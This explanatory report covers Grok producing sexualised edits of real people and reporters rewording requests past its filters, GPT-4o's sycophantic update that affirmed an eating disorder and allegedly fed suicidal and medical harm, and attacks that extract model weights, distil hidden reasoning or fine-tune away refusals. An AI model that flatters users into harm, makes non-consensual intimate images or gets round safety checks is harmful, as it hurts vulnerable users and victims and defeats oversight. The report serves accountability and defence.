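On the evening of 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, whether or not the user paid. It also announced a "geoblock", a limit based on the user's country. Where it is illegal to generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear, neither the Grok account nor "Grok in X" would do so. Gizmodo took the announcement to cover the Grok tabs as well as the account.

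The table shows which routes each step covered, going by X's announcements.

| Route | 9 January | 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the Grok account | Paying subscribers only | No revealing edits of real people, in any country |
| Grok tab on X | No limit | Blocked where such images are illegal |
| Edit button on X | No limit | Not named, though "Grok in X" may include it |
| Standalone app | No limit | Not named |
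| Grok website | No limit | Not named |

Reporters soon got past the new limits. Peters (2026) reported in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* that staff at The Verge used a free account on the Grok app that same evening to make revealing images of a person in a bikini. Matthews (2026) reported in the *Washington Times* that free users could still alter pictures with X's edit button on the afternoon of 15 January.

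WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reports that Grok's website removed clothing from images of men in tests with free accounts in Britain and the United States. In Britain, the app did the same after asking for a year of birth. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, gave Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, a picture of a person who appeared to be a woman and got a bikini version. Some of Bouchaud's other attempts failed, so the website and app had some moderation. Users of a pornography forum also reported mixed results, and one in Britain complained that Grok now blocked everything across four accounts.

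The country limits were uneven too. TechSpot (2026) reports that a British user who asked for such an image could get a refusal, but The Verge found that rewording the request often got around the refusal on X's own apps and website. A country limit also does not protect a British woman if someone in a country without such a law edits her photograph.

X and xAI described the measures differently. An X spokesperson told WIRED that they understood the country block to apply to both the app and the website. Musk attributed the problem to users' requests and occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. The hacking explanation fits some of the later workarounds but not the original surge, when AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough.

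The gaps persisted into February. When a reporter at The Verge tested Grok with pictures of himself, it removed his clothes from the images for free on the app, the website and the chatbot interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account. Nine Reuters reporters found that the chatbot still produced sexualised images after they told it that the people shown did not consent.

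### How far the images fell

On the public route, AI Forensics found that the share of the Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen sharply, to below 10%, by 13 and 14 January. Most of those images appeared before X announced its block, but the new filter was probably already running. Peters notes that *The Telegraph* reported on 13 January that Grok was censoring bikini requests.

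A paywall mainly reduces the number of images, while a filter reduces the share that are sexualised, so the two effects multiply. Of every 100 images before the paywall, 53 showed minimal attire. If paying users kept up their earlier pace and nobody new subscribed, there would be 22 images afterwards, about two of them showing minimal attire. The number of images showing minimal attire would therefore fall by about 96%. This is a rough estimate, because some free users probably did subscribe and subscribers may have changed their habits.

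People then adapted to the filter. Conger and colleagues report that by 22 January, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*, from April, describes dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people posted on X over the previous month. Users had asked Grok to copy a pose from a second picture, swap clothes between two photographs or turn a photograph into a video. None of the women were naked or appeared to be minors. Most of the posts disappeared after NBC News contacted xAI. X said that xAI's safeguards included prompt filters, frequent model updates and real-time analysis of attempts to evade them.

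Nobody outside the companies can say how much abuse moved to the private routes. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok in January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it much more explicit than anything on X. The analysis shows that Grok could still produce such content, but not how often people used it to target a real person, or whether they did so more after X restricted replies. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that looks for child abuse imagery, told NBC News that it could not search for criminal material behind Grok's paywall.

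### One capability behind several interfaces

An interface passes a user's photograph and instruction to a model. If the company filters requests in one interface, the model can still carry out the same instruction when it arrives through another. The 14 January block applied to every user of the Grok account, but each of them could open the website instead, so counting users would overstate the block's coverage.

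The company can close the gap by retraining the model so that it no longer makes such edits, or by placing a single filter where requests from all the interfaces meet. Otherwise, it has to filter every interface separately, including buttons and menus that are easy to forget, and add a filter for each new one. The January tests suggest that X and xAI were filtering interfaces separately, since the same request could fail in a reply and succeed on the website.

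xAI had a commercial reason not to remove the ability altogether. It had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content in August 2025, and Musk said in January that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, though not real ones. A model that could not produce nudity at all would end that product. A shared filter could preserve it, but would have to distinguish a real person from an invented one. An uploaded photograph is a strong clue, though an AI-generated portrait can look just as real.

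Starting with public replies was a reasonable choice. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people, so the edited picture often appeared under the victim's own post, where friends and strangers could see it. Restricting those replies removed that immediate audience. But anyone who made an image privately could still save and post it. The companies could also have restricted the other four routes at the same time.

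### The investigations

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. On 14 October 2026, Ofcom said it would now use the evidence it had gathered to decide whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did not comply, it will send the company a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is 10% of global turnover, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026).

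The case does not cover the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, because the Act has gaps in how it treats chatbots. Ofcom nevertheless says xAI agreed in January to stop people using that service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. This is hard to reconcile with what reporters found. Some of their tests may have come before the change, but The Verge's February test came after it, so the restrictions probably failed in some cases. The company, now called SpaceXAI after Musk's SpaceX bought it, has since blocked pornographic images on standalone Grok for people with British internet addresses.

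The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 8 January it ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have included them in the reports. AI Forensics, however, wrote in January that the law did not cover Grok's own website and app. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December.

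Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, though Malaysia restored access the same month. In March, a Dutch court ordered Grok to stop generating undressing images. xAI had argued in that case that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and told NBC News in April that it was "still very much underway".

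### The EU ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Companies may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to create this material or if it lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

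The requirement for safety measures matters most for a general tool like Grok, which also has many harmless uses. The requirement applies to the AI system rather than the platform that displays the images, so it should cover Grok's standalone app and website as well as X. How strict it is will depend on what authorities accept as "reasonable".

National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). People can also complain to those authorities or go to court. On the first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

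The ban had little immediate effect on specialist sites. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

The rules may also not cover some of the supply of nudification tools. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. The researchers want the ban to cover those sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

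## GPT-4o: an update that did harm and was reversed

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI put into its chatbot ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they proposed something dangerous. OpenAI first edited the system prompt and then returned ChatGPT users to the previous version, finishing five days after the rollout began. Replacing the model itself avoided the kind of gaps between interfaces that weakened the limits on Grok.

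About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the failure. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Other answers could have hurt someone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed.

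### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update | 0 |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete | 1 |
| Saturday and Sunday, 26–27 April | OpenAI monitors usage and user feedback, and concludes that the model is misbehaving | 2–3 |
| Late Sunday night, 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt | 3 |
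| Monday 28 April | The rollback starts | 4 |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours | 5 |

User feedback had helped persuade OpenAI by Sunday, within three days of the first release, that there was a problem, so OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to fix it. OpenAI does not say when the first complaint arrived.

OpenAI released a new system prompt on the same day it recognised the fault. Restoring the old weights took until Tuesday, even though the company already had them. A rollback replaces the model behind the whole service, while a prompt edit changes only text. OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep ChatGPT stable and avoid causing new faults.

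Editing the prompt was quicker than restoring the older version, but less effective. OpenAI says it made the edit to reduce "much of the negative impact", but gives no measurement of how well it worked. The model's learned tendency to flatter was still in the weights, so the edit was a stopgap until OpenAI restored the older version.

### How the training rewarded flattery

To train an update, OpenAI first has the model imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and the company scores the answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI calls each source of scores a reward signal, and the balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves.

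The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often indicates a real mistake, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. The update also included other changes, such as ones involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

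To take an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 40% of the total, the frank answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training begins to favour flattery. This happens whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total, and a developer who combines several small changes may pass that point without noticing.

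In its first account, OpenAI had blamed only an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

### Why the tests missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also went through safety tests, but these dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful output. Sycophancy can hurt users who mean no harm, so these tests were unlikely to catch it.

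OpenAI then compared the new version with the old one in an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. But these tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to get good ratings. A good result was weak evidence that the answers were good for users.

OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, came closest to finding the fault. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

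OpenAI's release process did not yet include a test for sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work did not yet affect launch decisions. OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, despite the unease of a few testers, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

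Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch. It said testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and change how it used feedback so as to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

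The commitment to act on testers' impressions addresses the April mistake most directly. But a company that wants to release its product still makes the decision, and OpenAI did not offer outsiders a role in checking it. OpenAI did promise to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected a small effect.

### Removal, return and retirement

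OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company brought it back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to the model and its eagerness to please. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and wanted more time to switch models for tasks such as coming up with creative ideas. The company then tried to make its newer models warmer and let users adjust that warmth.

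On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It did not mention the lawsuits over the model. Based on ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. The share was presumably higher among paying subscribers.

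OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page updated after the model's retirement from ChatGPT, confirms that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Businesses could keep running products built on it, and in principle someone could build another companion chatbot with it.

### The lawsuits

The faulty update was in use for only a few days, but the lawsuits over GPT-4o cover a much longer period, and several concern deaths after the rollback. If the allegations are true, the rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a dangerous model in use.

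The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and deepened his despair. OpenAI denies the allegations and attributes the harm to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In another suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, before he killed her and himself in August 2025.

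In February 2026 a California court grouped these nine suits with three others for joint handling in San Francisco. The judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number of suits at 33 by 1 December. The litigation could last for years.

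A central question in the joint proceedings is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside strict product liability, the rule that can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that a court allowed product claims against another chatbot company, Character AI, because the claims concerned specific design features. The families make a similar argument about ChatGPT.

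Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that suit because of the state case over Soelberg's mother's death, but on 13 April 2026 the judge allowed both cases to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Two suits concern medical advice that GPT-4o allegedly gave. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, sued in May 2026. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports their claim that on 31 May 2025, a month after the rollback, the chatbot encouraged him to combine two drugs. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued on 27 October 2026, alleging that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for reducing her medication and discouraged her from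 telling her doctors. Both cases are pending.

State governments have also sued OpenAI: Florida did so in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states treat the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. The cases are at an early stage in nine state courts.

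### How fast a version should go

Businesses that rely on a model have practical reasons to want it withdrawn slowly. They may have written and tested their instructions for that model, and a replacement may respond to them differently. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, and lets organisations keep some older models for a limited time while they adapt. Even with notice, customers can be unprepared. On 14 February 2026, a day after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, a customer of Microsoft's cloud service, Patel (2026), asked on a help forum in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry* whether GPT-4o and a smaller version would be withdrawn there too. Patel needed to switch before a live system went down.

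The families' lawyers see GPT-4o as a defective product that OpenAI should never have released in that form. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, accuses the company of knowingly exposing the public to physical and mental harm. On that view, customers' convenience is a poor reason to keep a version available. Nelson's parents apply the same principle to ChatGPT Health, a newer service that they want a court to pause.

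Wan's case shows most clearly the harm a delay might do. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). If OpenAI had kept to its August 2025 decision to withdraw the model, she would not have had it in ChatGPT for the last six months of her life. This does not establish that she would have lived, since the court has yet to examine what the chatbot told her and another model might have given similar advice. OpenAI responded that the case involved an older version and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations. If that was already true of the newer models it offered in 2025, it is also a reason OpenAI should have withdrawn GPT-4o sooner.

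Part of the conflict was avoidable, because businesses and the families are mostly concerned with different uses. A company that sorts invoices through the API needs the model to keep behaving the same way, whereas the alleged harm came from personal conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o in the API and left it out of ChatGPT from August 2025, as it eventually did in February. Subscribers who valued the model's company or its help with creative work would still have lost it. A longer handover benefited them, but they were also the people most exposed to the model's tendency to agree with its users.

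But removing one version may not end the behaviour. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father's lawsuit alleges that Mathias told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. By then, GPT-4o had been removed from ChatGPT for more than a month.

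## Copied models: what an API change can prevent and what no update can reach

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for every ChatGPT user because it controlled the weights. A rival can get around that control without breaking into a server by learning from a hosted model's answers. Model extraction uses those answers to work out some of the model's weights, while distillation uses them to train a new model to imitate it. A developer can make both harder by changing its API, but it cannot take back what people have already copied.

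### Recovering a model's last layer

A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) by scoring every token in its vocabulary. It first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, g. Its last layer, a large table of weights W, then turns g into the list of scores, z = Wg. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

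*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that this difference in size reveals information about the model. In a hypothetical model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, x and y, the last layer might give the tokens the scores x, y, x + y and 2x − y.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
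| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third row of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt will also produce a mixture of the first two rows, because only the two numbers in the hidden vector change from prompt to prompt. An outsider who sees only the scores can count the rows that are not mixtures of the others. This count, called the rank, is two here, so the outsider learns that the hidden vector has two numbers. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an openly available model, the rank rose with each query and stopped at 2,048, the model's true hidden size.

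The scores also reveal the last layer itself, up to an invertible linear transformation. For example, doubling every weight in W and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged, so an outsider cannot tell the two versions apart. The same holds for any invertible matrix G, since WG produces the same scores as W if every hidden vector is multiplied by G⁻¹.

Recovering the whole last layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's small ada model and $12 for babbage. The team also found the hidden size of two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the sizes but asked the team not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layer of those models would cost $2,000 to $8,000, and did not do it. The practical damage was small. The hidden size hints at how large a model is, but the researchers saw no obvious way to recover anything beyond the last layer and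 no immediate use for what they had recovered.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. They do not describe the exact changes, but they list the options. The attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could both see the probabilities of likely tokens and adjust the scores of chosen ones, so a provider could forbid using the two features together. It could also remove the adjustment feature, add noise to the scores or look for suspicious patterns of requests. Each option has drawbacks for honest customers, some of whom use score adjustments to keep a model's output to a fixed format. Keeping the weakness secret would not have been a safe alternative, because a second team discovered it independently.

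### Rivals trained on a model's answers

Distillation can use a model's ordinary answers as training material, so it doesn't depend on a flaw of this kind. A "student" model learns to reproduce what a "teacher" model writes. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

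In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, reasoning and software tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours.

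Google reported in the same month that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a 12 February letter to a congressional committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies were using "third-party routers" to get past its limits on access.

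The campaigns continued after they were publicized. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek had allegedly also begun passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and keeping its answers as training data. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information.

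OpenAI described a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. That is about four requests per user, too few for an ordinary rate limit to catch. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July, after linking related prompts to over 15,000 users. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether one actor was behind the whole campaign.

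The US government backs the companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. Some of the detail is unreliable. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025.

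### Countermeasures on live services

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Distillers get round this ban through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and several cloud services. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. In response, Anthropic tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the account types fraudsters had exploited most. It also built tools to recognise groups of accounts acting together and shared warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers.

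Fable 5 had a classifier for distillation attempts from its release in June. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that users would be able to see when this safeguard was triggered. Separate safeguards against people using Fable 5 to build competing models would make the model less useful to them without notice. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. A distiller who doesn't notice the changes may train on poor data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake may also rely on a worse answer without knowing why.

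Much of the later work protects hidden reasoning, which is more useful to a student model than the final answer because it records the steps. OpenAI and Anthropic send this reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, distillers got the reasoning without breaking the encryption by moving the encrypted text into a different conversation and asking a model there to write it out. OpenAI closed a route that had let people recover another user's reasoning this way, and began holding back streamed output that might expose hidden reasoning.

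According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's servers now check that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let it go ahead without the reasoning. The company phased in the check. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers everyone. A distiller with an older account can therefore avoid the check by using one of the earlier models.

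On several models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. This stops banned distillers from continuing with the same material in a new account.

These checks also affect developers with no interest in distillation. Developers may have to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through. Dropping the reasoning avoids the error, but Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces, which customers pay for.

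### How much the defences achieve

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, and that Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, and lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

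The evidence comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company does not know how long the defences will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. Honest customers can therefore be charged for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would pay for 1,000 blocked requests in every million honest ones if Anthropic charged for every mistaken block.

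OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports an even larger improvement. Automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. A distiller who wants a million pieces of reasoning would need about 1.9 million requests at the old rate and 500 million at the new one, which would be much more expensive and easier to detect. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate of attacks on the reasoning behind the current request fell less, from 22.9% to 0.9%. These were internal tests, and human attackers may find methods that the automated attacks missed.

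A little outside evidence comes from independent researchers, who found in early July that they could extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by passing it to a weaker model from the same company. Tom's Hardware reports that the same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the report. OpenAI still has to ensure that partner-hosted versions of its models have the same protection. Abraham and Bucknall found the same gap between clouds with content filters.

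A rival that harvests less of a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily end up with a proportionally weaker copy. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and answers that ordinary users see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first student usually did better after initial training. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and fell behind when it had less. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, also found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the student is trained further. Hiding the reasoning probably makes copying harder, but a rival can still learn a great deal from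 the visible answers.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. A ban or an API check does nothing about those logs, because the conversations never pass through a distiller's own account.

### The accused companies and the critics

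Moonshot denied in July creating Kimi K3 by distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* (2026), and neither did Z.ai, a Chinese developer that Anthropic accused in October. China's government rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI.

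Critics point out that the American companies also trained on other people's work without permission, including pirated books and articles taken from websites. American developers use Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the US company Thinking Machines used other models, including Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

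Whether distillation is acceptable depends partly on how it is done. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities breaks a provider's rules regardless of one's view of distillation, and so does extracting reasoning that the provider has encrypted. Training a model on answers that a customer has paid for is much closer to what the whole industry does. The American companies' strongest argument against distillation is about safety, because a student model can learn the original model's abilities without acquiring its classifiers or its tendency to refuse.

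How much the Chinese companies gained is also unclear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the core question. Anthropic's February figures can't answer it because they count exchanges, not how much a student model learned from them. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, which is weak evidence that its models depend on Claude, although it may have taken more from other companies.

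### Weights that nobody can recall

Distillation can also move an ability permanently out of its developer's reach. Anthropic says Z.ai extracted cyber abilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the US government's testers judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date, able to build complete exploits. If Anthropic is right, banning Z.ai's accounts now may limit its next model, but won't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

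The American company Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and later tried to withdraw it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the model, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory recommended that people stop distributing versions of the model without added safety measures. Runway removed its official repository from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, without a public explanation.

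The removal barely affected the model's availability. Other users had already saved the file, and a copy soon appeared on the same site under another account. The people most affected were those whose software downloaded the model from Runway's address, since it stopped working until its developers pointed it to a copy. Thousands of modified versions also remained in circulation. The original software included a filter for sexual images, but it was a separate component that anyone running the model could switch off.

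Theft also puts copies of a model beyond its developer's control. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove them from people's own computers.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that access controls fail once a model is widely available, whether through an open release, a leak or an independent copy. They conclude that AI companies should build their own hacking agents, confined to audited test environments, so that defenders can predict attacks. Their argument implies that the harm from a released model depends partly on how well its targets are protected, which defenders can still improve after the release.

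### Safeguards built in before release

If nobody can update the copies, any protection has to be in the weights from the start and has to withstand attempts to remove it. The usual protection, training a model to refuse, does not withstand such attempts. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on just ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They did this through OpenAI's own service, where the company could screen customers' training data, but nobody can screen the data people use to fine-tune downloaded weights.

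Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to train away, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. When another team led by Qi re-tested two such methods in 2024, small changes to the fine-tuning set-up defeated them. A developer who tests a safeguard against only one form of attack may therefore badly overestimate it, and cannot correct the mistake after an open release.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model would never learn it. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on data that included documents related to biological threats and others on data without them. An automatic filter checked the documents in stages and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did far worse on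 questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects.

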